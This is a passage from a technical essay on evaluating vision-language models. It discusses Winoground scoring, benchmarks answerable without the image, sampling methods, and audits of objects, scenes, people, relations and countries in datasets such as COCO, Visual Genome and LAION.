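Decoder models have since improved a great deal. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The previous best was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with special prompting. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reached 66.0% with an open model by giving it a diagram of who does what to whom in each caption. With 400 items, both new scores have an interval of about ±4.5 points, so they are not clearly different. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score is probably a minimum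 for what current models can do. Zhu and colleagues used it because GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities from which they calculate similarities.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. Their alternative adds up the two correct similarities in an item and checks whether the total exceeds that of the two incorrect ones. In the table above, the sums are 0.30 + 0.26 = 0.56 and 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.53, so the item counts as correct. The model there tends to give the first photograph higher similarities whatever the caption. This makes the item fail the image score, but it adds the same amount to both sums and so cancels out.

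Random similarities pass this test half the time. A small SigLIP model rises from 10.25% under the old score to 67% under the new one, clearly above chance. A model can therefore have a group score below 16.7% and still detect some of the difference between the captions, which qualifies the first conclusion.

GPT-4.1 rises to 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance. The comparison favors the model because the human figure comes from the stricter score and from people who never saw the two pictures side by side. To turn gains on the new score into gains on the old one, Zhu and colleagues further train a model on its own pairings of the test items. This training uses no correct answers, but it relies on knowing that each item contains exactly two images and two captions that pair off. Someone searching a photo collection has no such guarantee, so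 the original image score is more relevant to that use.

How the question is asked also affects the result. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) split Winoground items into single choices and asked for an explanation with each answer. On one kind of choice, Qwen-VL, an open model, scored 71.5% with one order of answer and explanation and 42.5% with the other. LLaVA, another open model, nearly always picked the first image, so it scored about 95% when the first was correct and 0.8% when the second was.

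### Tests that models can pass without the image

Writing 400 items by hand is slow, so other researchers generated wrong captions automatically. The ARO benchmark of 2023 has more than 50,000 test cases, many made by swapping or reordering words in captions of existing images. Both a reader and a language model can reject one of its wrong captions, "the grass is eating the horse", without seeing any picture.

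In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh and colleagues showed that a model that saw only the text could often find the right caption in such tests, because the wrong ones were nonsensical or clumsy. According to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, they then had a language model write fluent wrong captions, which brought text-only models down to chance. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) rebuilt ARO's word-order tests with the original code and found that in 18% of items, one of the supposedly scrambled captions was identical to the correct one.

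The flaw persists. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) ran a composition test called CompHall with the real images and again with plain gray ones. On questions about parts and wholes, the open model InternVL3-8B scored 90.3% both times, where chance is 33.3%. The percentages imply only 31 such questions, but 500 additional ones gave similar results, 94.8% with the image and 92.8% without. A model can answer these questions by knowing which things usually have which parts. Over the whole test, however, the real images raised the score from 39.2% to 56.5%.

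MMStar is a harder case because its makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the images. It has 1,500 four-option multiple-choice questions, divided evenly among six categories. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on these questions with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same either way.

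Many of the ties on MMStar could occur by chance, so they don't show that a fifth of its questions can be answered without the images. With three models, the average on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are common even when blind answers have nothing to do with the question. Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times and found ties on 17.0% of questions on average. The unshuffled data had a tie rate 3.2 points higher, and no shuffle produced as many ties.

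All three models answered 164 of the 303 questions wrong both with and without the image, which suggests that these questions are too hard or have faulty answer keys. All three were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where textbook knowledge could plausibly replace the picture, and it was absent for coarse perception. The excess also depends on which models are included. Without gpt-5-nano, which gave no readable answer to two-thirds of the questions asked without the image, it was 7.7 points.

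The audit also found 134 questions on which every readable model answer was the same option but the answer key gave a different one. Some of these keys are probably wrong. But when two of the models erred on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so agreement among models cannot establish which keys are wrong. Degtiarev and colleagues leave that decision to human reviewers.

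### Good items and broad coverage

These repairs make each item more informative, but they don't add concepts. SugarCrepe has much better wrong answers but still covers only what COCO's photographs and captions cover. *Whispers from the Neighbors* reports that the correct caption is an existing COCO caption in 7,504 of SugarCrepe's 7,511 items. Four people devised Winoground's items, and the images came from one picture agency. Thrush and colleagues note that Winoground is only in English and that its annotators came disproportionately from the United States. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, lists "limited domains" and small size among Winoground's weaknesses.

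Conversely, a set can have wide coverage but poor items. A collection of kitchen photographs from every country would be a poor test of vision if all its questions were like "What colour is the banana?".

Improving the items can even make a test set less representative. Much of what people photograph is typical, and knowing what is typical lets a model answer without the image. If test-makers delete every question that a model answers correctly without the image, the remaining set will have a larger share of odd scenes and unexpected answers. That is sensible for testing whether a model uses the image, but the score will probably understate how often the model is right in everyday use.

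It is easier to say how often test-makers consider either property for text than for images. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The review allowed benchmarks that include images but was not about vision-language models, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
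|---|---|
| Define the ability or behaviour they measure | 78.2% |
| Choose items purely by convenience | 12.3% |
| Choose items partly by convenience | 27.0% |
| Use random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Most benchmark-makers say what they want to measure, although Bean and colleagues judged almost half of the definitions to be contested. Far fewer choose items in a way that would justify generalizing from them. Convenience sampling means using whatever data is readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so the results would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

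### The case for small sets

Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-designed benchmark can support its claims better than a large one, at less cost. Winoground's 400 items, for example, were enough to establish a 71-point gap, and its small size made Diwan's re-analysis possible. In 2024, *UniBench*, by Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, compared 59 models, mostly dual encoders, on 53 benchmarks. It found that a thousandfold increase in training data barely helped on tests of relations and reasoning, though it helped a lot on other tests. The weakness found with Winoground therefore also appears on other benchmarks.

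A stronger argument comes from studies in which a small, selected set ranks models almost exactly as a huge pool does. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, began with a version of Torralba and Efros's guessing game. Given an image and its question, a simple classifier named the source among 16 multiple-choice benchmarks 79% of the time, where chance is about 6%. The same method got 98% right on 11 benchmarks with open-ended questions. Since each benchmark evidently had its own character, Suzuki and Ozawa pooled 26 benchmarks of the two kinds, 93,996 items in all, and selected 1,000 items by a method called farthest-point sampling:

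1. Convert each item's image and text into lists of numbers with pretrained encoders, and join the lists. Every item is now a point in a space where similar items lie close together.
2. Pick one item at random.
3. For every remaining item, measure the distance to the nearest item already picked. Add the item for which this distance is greatest.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set has 1,000 items.

If *S* is the set of items picked so far and *f*(*x*) is the point for item *x*, the next item is the *x* outside *S* with the largest value of min ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ over all *y* in *S*.

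Farthest-point sampling aims for balance in the space of encoder features, meaning an even spread, and ignores how common each kind of item is. For example, suppose six items lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, and the first pick is the item at 0. The second pick is the item at 10, because it is the farthest away. The third is the item at 6, which is 4 away from its nearest picked neighbour, more than any other remaining item. These picks include both isolated items and only one of the four clustered between 0 and 3, whereas a random draw of three would include two of those four on average.

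Suzuki and Ozawa ranked 27 models on the selected items and compared the result with each model's average rank over all 26 benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.836 for a random draw of 1,000 items. Some of that advantage arises because the average rank weights every benchmark equally, while a random draw takes most of its items from the largest benchmarks. A random draw of the same number of items from each benchmark would have been a fairer comparison. Still, about 1% of the items were enough to closely reproduce the models' ranking across all the benchmarks.

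Other methods also reduce the amount of testing needed. Al-Tahan and colleagues used correlations between results to reduce their 53 benchmarks to seven, one for each broad type of task. Evaluating a model then takes five minutes on one processor instead of more than two hours. They also found that ImageNet could not replace the other benchmarks, because its results correlate poorly or negatively with those of 18 of them.

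Item response methods, which Polo and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, start from records of which earlier models answered which items correctly. They extend the mixed model that NIST used by giving each item a second number, its discrimination *b*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (*a* − *d*).

An item with a high *b* separates models whose ability *a* is just above the item's difficulty *d* from models just below it, so a few such items can place a new model on the scale. DatBench, which Joshi and colleagues released in January 2026, makes evaluation more efficient and also corrects faulty test data. According to Degtiarev and colleagues, it audits 33 vision-language datasets for problems such as wrong answer keys and questions that can be answered without the image, and provides a cleaned suite.

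### Why agreement with a pool does not show coverage

All of these methods take an existing pool as the standard. Suppose two models score 80% and 78% on the pool, and a subset ranks them in the same order. Suppose also that 10% of users' questions concern things the pool lacks, such as charcoal stoves, and that the models answer 40% and 70% of those questions correctly. Their accuracy for users is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% and 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 70 = 77.2%, so the second model is better. The subset would agree with the pool equally well if the 40% and 70% were swapped, so its agreement can't be used to infer how accurate the models are on the missing content.

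Suzuki and Ozawa's own experiments come close to showing that a varied selection cannot make up for what its source pool leaves out. They split the benchmarks into two halves by how well their rankings agreed with the overall average. When they drew the 1,000 items only from the half that agreed worst, spreading the picks as widely as possible, the correlation with the full average fell from 0.969 to 0.726. At least one benchmark in that half did better than the selected mixture. The correlation was low partly because they had chosen those benchmarks for their poor agreement. But they could detect the drop only by comparing against the full pool. That pool consists of questions in English about single images, and there is no larger pool against which to measure what it leaves out.

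Selecting items by how well they distinguish between models can narrow coverage further. If every earlier model failed the items on charcoal stoves, those items don't separate the models, and a procedure built to reproduce rankings can drop them without changing the result. But they may be the most important items in the pool for a developer whose users cook on charcoal.

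## Audits of objects, scenes and actions

A subset can at best reproduce the pool it comes from, so finding out what a pool lacks requires examining the pool itself. Several groups have done this for image datasets by counting the objects, scenes, people and actions in them. Some of the gaps come from choices the dataset-makers made before collecting any photographs.

### How objects and photographs got into COCO

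Lin and colleagues drew COCO's object categories from several sources. They combined the categories of PASCAL VOC, an older object-recognition dataset, with frequent words for visible things, and asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they could see indoors and outdoors. They scored the resulting 272 candidates from 1 to 5, considering how common each was, how useful in applications and how different from the rest, and chose 91. They excluded things without clear boundaries, such as sky and grass, and used only everyday names, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd".

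COCO's 2014 release dropped another eleven categories, leaving the 80 that later researchers generally use. There were too many hats, shoes and eyeglasses to outline. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and hard to label. Plates were easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables, while blenders and hair brushes were too rare. These omissions make sense for a dataset meant for outlining objects precisely, but a score on the 80 categories doesn't measure how well a model recognizes doors, which are among the things a blind person might most want a phone to find.

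A Flickr search for a single object mostly returns pictures in which that object is large and centred. When building COCO, Lin and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with one of 40 types of scene. These searches returned more cluttered pictures, which usually contained other objects too. Workers then removed the remaining posed pictures. COCO photographs show objects from 3.5 categories on average. Only 10% show just one category, compared with over 60% in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC.

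Searching for pairs of objects, such as "dog" and "car", gave COCO cluttered pictures, which make a harder and more realistic test. But the searches also influenced which objects appear together, so COCO is a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary photographs.

Eight workers checked each photograph for the chosen categories, and a category was kept if even one of them marked it. Lin and colleagues estimate that this caught over 99% of those categories where they were present, but nobody looked for anything outside the list.

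### Free descriptions of the same photographs

Krishna and colleagues built Visual Genome from about a third of COCO's photographs, without using a fixed list of categories. Workers drew boxes on each photograph and described what was in each box in their own words, and a similarity check kept them from repeating earlier descriptions. Workers then extracted objects, attributes and relations from the text. For example, "man jumping over a fire hydrant" gives the objects "man" and "fire hydrant" and the relation "jumping over".

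The result was 18,136 object categories, about 200 times as many as COCO's 91, and 13,894 distinct relations, all without adding photographs. Most categories have few labelled objects, and the average across all categories is 14. Free naming can also give one concept two labels, such as "cup" and "mug".

The photographs themselves still lean towards sport. When Krishna and colleagues sorted them into ImageNet-style categories, the most common was "ski", with 2,612 images, followed by "ballplayer" and "racket". They attribute the excess of skiing and surfing to the source of the images, so adding more labels could not correct it.

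### The same photographs in later tests

The composition test ARO shows how much a new test can leave out when it reuses an old dataset. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO's relation items from Visual Genome's photographs and GQA, a later set of annotations for them. They kept only objects that spanned at least a quarter of both the photograph's width and its height. They discarded pairs of objects from the same category and cropped each picture to the two objects. They also removed relations such as "near", because "the dog is near the tree" stays true when the two objects swap places.

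Each filter makes the items clearer, but together they leave 48 relations between large objects and would exclude a small stove at the back of a kitchen.

Several other tests draw on the same two datasets. Three of them, Probe-R, Probe-C and Probe-B, come from *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023). *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) describes another, FOIL, in which a caption has one wrong noun. The same paper introduces SVO-Probes, which has a different source.

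| Test | What the model has to notice | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations and attributes | Swapped objects or properties | Visual Genome |
| ARO, word order | Scrambled captions | COCO and Flickr30k |
| SugarCrepe | Fluent but wrong captions | COCO |
| FOIL | One wrong noun | COCO |
| Probe-R | An unlikely relation or subject | Visual Genome |
| Probe-C | A wrong attribute or object | COCO |
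| Probe-B | Objects with the background removed | COCO |
| SVO-Probes | A wrong subject, verb or object | Google Image Search |

Visual Genome's photographs all come from COCO, so the first seven rows come almost entirely from one collection. HICO, a dataset of people interacting with objects, also reuses COCO's label list and covers only its 80 objects.

An experiment by Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggests how much it matters when training and test data share a source. They trained the same model design once on COCO's captions and once on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million web images with alt-text. On FOIL, which is built from COCO, the COCO-trained version scored 72.0% and the web-trained version 55.4%, a lead of 16.6 points. On SVO-Probes, the lead was only 3.7 points (68.0% against 64.3%).

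COCO's captions fit their images better than alt-text does, which could explain a lead on both tests. The much larger lead on FOIL is harder to explain without some benefit from familiar material. However, the comparison is imperfect because the words in SVO-Probes come from Conceptual Captions, which should have helped the web-trained version on that test.

### Scenes, sizes and people

*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that looks for imbalances in an image dataset's objects, people and, where locations are known, countries. One of its measures is scene diversity. A classifier trained on Places, a scene-recognition dataset, assigns each image to one of 16 scene groups, such as "home or hotel". For each kind of object, the tool then computes the entropy of the scene groups in which that object appears, the same measure of variety as in the example of kitchens and streets.

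With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits and has a maximum of 4 bits for 16 groups. An object with 95% of its images in one group and 5% in another has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits. An object whose images are spread evenly over eight groups has an entropy of 3 bits.

In COCO, people appear in many kinds of scenes, while baseball gloves appear almost only on baseball fields. This may be representative, since most photographs of baseball gloves are taken there. It becomes a problem when someone claims that a model recognises baseball gloves in any setting, because COCO has hardly any pictures of one on a sidewalk or a kitchen chair.

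A narrow range of scenes can inflate a model's score if the model uses the background as a clue. Schiappa and colleagues tested whether models do this with Probe-B, which replaces the backgrounds of COCO photographs with black, gray, random noise or an unrelated scene. They concluded that models tend not to rely on context for most objects, so a narrow range of scenes may not inflate the score much for those objects.

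The accuracy of the entropy depends on the scene classifier. Wang and colleagues note that the best model's top prediction across all 365 scene types in Places was correct for only 55.19% of images, so they use 16 broad groups instead. Mistaking an aquarium for the inside of a church then doesn't affect the entropy, because both belong to "indoor cultural", but confusions between groups remain.

These errors can make an object's surroundings look more varied than they are. Suppose every picture of an object comes from one scene group, so its true entropy is zero. If the classifier gets 10% of the pictures wrong and spreads those pictures evenly over the other 15 groups, the measured entropy is 0.86 bits, about three times that of the 95:5 object. Errors could also make the surroundings look less varied. A classifier that has learned to associate gloves with baseball fields might assign a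 glove in a kitchen to a sports field.

Rare objects have a further problem, because the scene entropy measured from *n* images cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits. Five pictures of an object in five different scenes give 2.3 bits, even if the object appears in many more kinds of scene in real life.

To measure size, the tool computes the fraction of the image that each object occupies and sorts all the objects in the dataset into five bins with equal numbers of objects. If size were unrelated to category, 20% of airplanes would be in the largest bin, which starts at 9.3% of the image. In COCO, 77% of airplanes and 73% of pizzas are in that bin. COCO has few airplanes high in the sky and many on the ground close to the camera. Lin and colleagues tried to avoid large, centred objects, but their success varied by category, so a model's score on airplanes mostly reflects how well it handles large ones.

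Whether a category looks rare can also depend on the comparison. Ovens and refrigerators each have fewer labelled examples than the median COCO category, but about twice as many as the average appliance. Balancing the whole dataset would therefore require more examples of refrigerators, but balancing only the appliances would not. Toasters are rare by either comparison.

Datasets are also uneven in which objects appear together. A person appears in 43% of COCO's images of food, but in 15% of those with broccoli and 56% of those with hot dogs. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether a broccoli image contains a person would be right 85% of the time.

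To analyse how people are shown, Wang and colleagues used labels that other researchers had added to COCO. An image is labelled male if at least one caption includes the word "man" and none includes "woman", and female if the reverse is true. The labels therefore reflect how caption writers perceived people's gender, and allow only two categories. Images labelled female more often show indoor scenes, such as shopping and dining, while those labelled male more often show sports fields or water, ice and snow. Men also take up more of the picture, 27% on average against 14% for women.

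Skin tone labels show a similar pattern. People with lighter skin appear more often in homes and hotels and alongside beds and couches, while people with darker skin appear more often in outdoor transport scenes and alongside buses and motorcycles. People also tend to appear smaller and further from the centre of the image as skin tone gets darker.

These differences complicate any comparison of a model's accuracy between groups of people. A model might be right on 90% of outdoor pictures and 80% of indoor ones, whoever is in them. If 70% of the pictures of men and 40% of the pictures of women are outdoors, the model would score 87% for men and 84% for women. The three-point gap would come entirely from the settings of the pictures. Differences in setting can also hide a real gap, if the group that the model handles worse appears more often in easier scenes. Comparing men and women who appear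 in the same type of scene and at similar sizes in the picture would help to separate these explanations.

A dataset can show men and women with an object equally often but in different roles. In OpenImages, another large dataset, men and women appear about equally often in pictures with an organ (the musical instrument). Wang and colleagues estimated the distance between the person and the organ and found that the men were usually playing it, while the women were often only in the same room.

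### Relations and verbs

The relations in Visual Genome have a long tail. The most common is "on", and the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common relation appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) sorted 50 of the relations into types.

| Type | Examples | Number of relations | Share of instances |
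|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | above, behind, under | 15 | 50.0% |
| Possessive | has, part of, wearing | 8 | 40.9% |
| Semantic, mainly activities | carrying, eating, using | 24 | 8.7% |
| Other | for, from, made of | 3 | 0.3% |

Activities make up nearly half of the relation types but less than a tenth of the examples, and "using" and "holding" account for about a third of those activity examples. On a test with these proportions, a model could get 90% of the geometric and possessive relations right, get every other item wrong, and still score 82%.

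Many of the relations are also easy to guess. Zellers and colleagues found that, for a pair of objects known only by name, guessing the pair's most frequent relation was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent relations included the correct one 97% of the time. A rule that detected the objects and chose their most frequent relation beat the best earlier systems. A test that keeps relations in their natural proportions can therefore largely measure object recognition and knowledge of which relations are usual for each pair.

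Test-makers who want to examine actions have to collect them deliberately. Of the datasets that Hendricks and Nematzadeh compare, imSitu has the most verbs. Its evaluation set has about 25,000 images for 504 verbs, an average of about 50 per verb, and annotators judged that the verbs could be reliably recognised in pictures. But imSitu has no sentences and no deliberately mismatched images, so it cannot directly test whether a model can tell a correct description from one with the wrong verb.

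SVO-Probes fills that gap with 421 verbs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh built it in stages:

1. They chose verbs from Conceptual Captions that were either in imSitu or frequent in the captions.
2. They extracted combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "girl, lie, grass", and kept those for which another combination differed only in the verb, such as "girl, sit, grass".
3. They searched Google for five images per combination, and workers checked that all three elements were visible. 58% of the images passed.
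4. Workers wrote a sentence for each image. This step succeeded for 86% of them.
5. Workers confirmed that the sentence for one image did not fit the image for the altered combination. 68% of these pairs passed.

The filters make the labels reliable, but they probably also favour actions that a search engine can find and a still photograph can capture. The remaining images are also unevenly distributed. To rank verbs by difficulty, Hendricks and Nematzadeh required at least 30 mismatched images per combination, which left 147 of the 421 verbs.

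Even that ranking is rough. The ten hardest verbs they list run alphabetically from "argue" to "decorate", so they may be only the first ten of a longer list of tied verbs. They also found, to their surprise, that verbs in imSitu were harder for their main model than verbs outside it. imSitu doesn't include "swim", though swimming is easy to see in photographs.

The broader finding, that models have more trouble with verbs than with subjects or objects, is firmer. On mismatched pairs, the main model correctly rejected 52.4% of those with a wrong object, 39.5% with a wrong subject and 27.8% with a wrong verb. The order stayed the same whether the combinations were rare or frequent in the training captions. The models date from before 2022, so the exact percentages are little guide to how current models perform.

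Researchers still use the set but have changed how they score it. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) counts an item as correct if the right image gets a higher similarity score than the wrong one. Hendricks and Nematzadeh had rejected ranking because a model that assigned 0.91 to the right image and 0.90 to the wrong one would pass. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

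*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) instead masks the verb in each caption and has the model predict it. Even with the whole image masked, the correct verb was among the top five predictions about 60% of the time. As in Visual Genome, the answer is largely predictable from the nouns.

### Averaging over items or over relations

When some relations have far more items than others, an evaluator can compute accuracy for each relation and average those figures, instead of averaging over all items. This makes a large difference on ARO, where "to the left of" and "to the right of" account for 15,482 of the 23,937 relation items, or 65%. The most common relation in Visual Genome's original annotations was "on", so either GQA's annotations or ARO's filters must have changed the proportions.

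Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the average over relations and publish the counts needed to calculate the average over items. The two averages for the 13 spatial relations compare as follows. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that the researchers trained further, with reordered captions as wrong answers.

| Model | Average over 13 spatial relations | Average over 19,990 spatial items |
|---|---|---|
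| CLIP | 56% | 50% |
| NegCLIP | 66% | 55% |
| BLIP | 66% | 55% |
| X-VLM | 74% | 58% |

The models score 49% to 52% on left and right, where chance is 50%, and items testing these two relations far outnumber the rest. NegCLIP's published accuracy over all 48 relations is 80%, but its accuracy per item would be no higher than about 63% even if it had answered every non-spatial item correctly.

Both averages are correct. The higher one is similar to the score on a balanced set, while the lower one measures performance on a mix of questions that no particular group of users is known to ask. Left and right, for example, would matter far more in a navigation app than in a photo search.

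Averaging over relations has its own problems. "Beneath" has ten items but counts as much as "to the left of", which has 7,741. For NegCLIP, those ten items contribute about 72% of the variance in the spatial average, if the items are independent. "Below", "beneath" and "under" also count as three relations although they mean nearly the same thing, so the weight given to that meaning depends on how the list was drawn up. A large test can also have very few items for a particular relation. NegCLIP was right on all ten items for "walking in", but ten items are too few to prove much, as with the ten charcoal stoves.

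The choice of weighting also matters in SVO-Probes, which has about 12,000 matching pairs and 36,000 mismatched ones. The main model was right on 93.8% of the matching pairs and 34.8% of the mismatched ones. Hendricks and Nematzadeh weight the two equally and report 64.3%, whereas the average over all pairs would be about 50%. Equal weighting is better here, because a model that always answered "no match" would score 75% if all pairs were averaged.

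### Measuring concept coverage

Counting can measure a dataset's coverage when the dataset has a list of labels. Comparing coverage across datasets with different lists requires a common scale, which researchers have tried to derive from a model.

In *ELEVATER*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) assembled 20 image-classification datasets and 35 object-detection datasets into two test suites. To compare the suites' variety with that of established datasets, they encoded the category names with CLIP's text encoder and computed the standard deviation of the embeddings.

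| Dataset or suite | Category names | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000-class version | 1,000 | 0.610 |
| ELEVATER, classification | 1,151 | 0.680 |
| LVIS | 1,723 | 0.533 |
| ELEVATER, detection | 314 | 0.619 |

LVIS, an object-detection dataset, has more than five times as many names as ELEVATER's detection suite but a smaller spread. The suite ranges from chess pieces to underwater animals, so its names may well be more varied. But a dataset can cover more and still have a smaller spread. For example, two names at −1 and 1 on a line have a standard deviation of 1, and adding a third at 0 increases coverage but lowers the standard deviation to 0.82.

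The measure also doesn't depend on the images or how many there are. PKLot, a dataset of parking lots, supplies two of the detection suite's 314 names but over half of the objects marked in the suite's test images. Another of the 35 datasets, made from a Mountain Dew commercial, has a single test image. Since Li and colleagues average their results over datasets, that image counts as much as all 1,242 of PKLot's.

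Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look at the content of the items instead of the names of categories. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express a language model's internal state as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, and an automatic procedure gives it a description. The coverage of concept *c* in benchmark *b* is

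*χ*(*b*, *c*) = *A*(*b*, *c*) / mean of *A*(*b*, *c′*) over all concepts *c′*,

where *A*(*b*, *c*) is the feature's average activation per token (a word or piece of a word) in each item, added up over the items. If a benchmark activated three features with totals of 6, 3 and 0, their coverage would be 2, 1 and 0.

One audit used the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to measure how well ten text benchmarks cover different concepts. A few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. English football was near the top, and an assistant's refusal to step outside its professional role was near the bottom. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1%, altogether.

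Results for a single benchmark need more care, because most concepts are irrelevant to it. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. A separate analysis of SWE-Bench, a programming test, found that compilation and computer security were under-represented. This is consistent with the test's sources, since none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

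This method reflects how often a concept comes up, unlike the spread of names. But an active feature only shows that the text involves a concept, and the question may be about something else. Llama 3.1 8B also processes only text. The feature for adjusting image contrast, for example, responded to editing scripts and tutorials. Using the method on a vision-language test would require features that respond to what is in the pictures.

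Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a concept that the model does not represent. The same problem would arise with images. If a model had no feature for charcoal stoves, an audit based on its features could not show that a test lacked them, and the model would probably be bad at recognising them too. The spread of names has a similar limitation, since it describes only the names already on the list. To find such a gap, an auditor needs a list of concepts from outside both the dataset and the model, such as one compiled from what the intended users photograph.

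## Audits of countries and regions

Auditors have a complete list of countries and their populations to compare a dataset against, which they lack for concepts. Finding out where the images come from is hard, because few image datasets record it.

### Early counts from photo metadata

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) inferred which countries the photographs in Open Images and ImageNet came from, using their accompanying text and data linked to their web addresses. The method identified a country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of those were from the United States, and 60% were from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% were from China and 2% from India, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. The method located a smaller proportion of the pictures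 in ImageNet. About 45% of those it located were from the US, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

These figures describe only the pictures that the method could locate, which may differ from the rest. But the two groups would have to differ greatly to change the conclusion. For China's share of Open Images to match its 18% of the world's population, about 23% of the unlocated pictures would have to come from China.

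Shankar and colleagues also asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of their own community that matched a list of labels. The workers had trouble with some labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position, and "Captain America". Adding more Indian photographs would not make such labels more relevant to India.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Flickr's location data to map the Flickr photographs in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images. They published density maps, not each country's share of the photographs. Compared with a map of world population, all three datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

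DeVries and colleagues attributed part of the problem to language. Dataset-makers usually start with a list of English words and collect pictures that people have tagged with them. This misses pictures tagged in other languages and things that have no English name. When the researchers searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. The paper showed only selected examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

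### Reading the country from the caption

Web collections rarely include reliable location data. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used captions instead. They studied three large collections with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. From each they took up to a million captioned images for each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags. Their method has four steps:

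1. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts any place name from the caption, such as "Cambridge".
2. A search finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a gazetteer that lists places and their countries.
3. Gemini reads the caption again alongside these matches and chooses a country, or answers that the caption names no place.
4. An image classifier checks that the picture shows the thing in question, since a caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the residents.

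On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of the countries in the labels.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the samples with a known country. South America supplied 1.8%, and Africa, where about a fifth of the world's people live, supplied 3.8%. The three collections were similarly skewed, with 12 of the top 15 countries in common, so test sets drawn from all three would mostly have the same gaps.

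Basu and colleagues also translated Re-LAION captions from four other languages into English and examined them. The percentages below are averages over the things they studied.

| Captions | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION, English | 42.8 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DataComp1B, English | 33.6 | 1.9 | 39.2 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
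| CC12M, English | 36.9 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Re-LAION, Spanish | 18.0 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Re-LAION, Greek | 20.2 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Re-LAION, Japanese | 14.7 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Re-LAION, Hindi | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Collecting captions in more languages would therefore change the mix of countries considerably. None of these four languages improves Africa's representation, which stays below 4% in every row.

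The main weakness of the method is that 55% to 58% of the English captions name no place. In Re-LAION, this proportion ranges from 17% for hotels to 83% for kitchens. If the three leading countries have 48% of the captions that name a place, their share of all captions could be from about 21% to 78%. Reporting bias probably makes 48% an underestimate, because someone in Ohio selling a house to other Americans has less reason to mention the country than a travel writer in Kenya.

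### Wealth, real-world counts and variety

A country's share of the captions correlates strongly with its gross domestic product (GDP), at 0.82 overall. In Re-LAION, the correlations with population (0.26) and GDP per person (0.22) are much weaker. For houses, the correlation with GDP is only 0.28. Europe supplies 61% of them, perhaps because of property listings. One sample caption advertises a detached house in Rochester.

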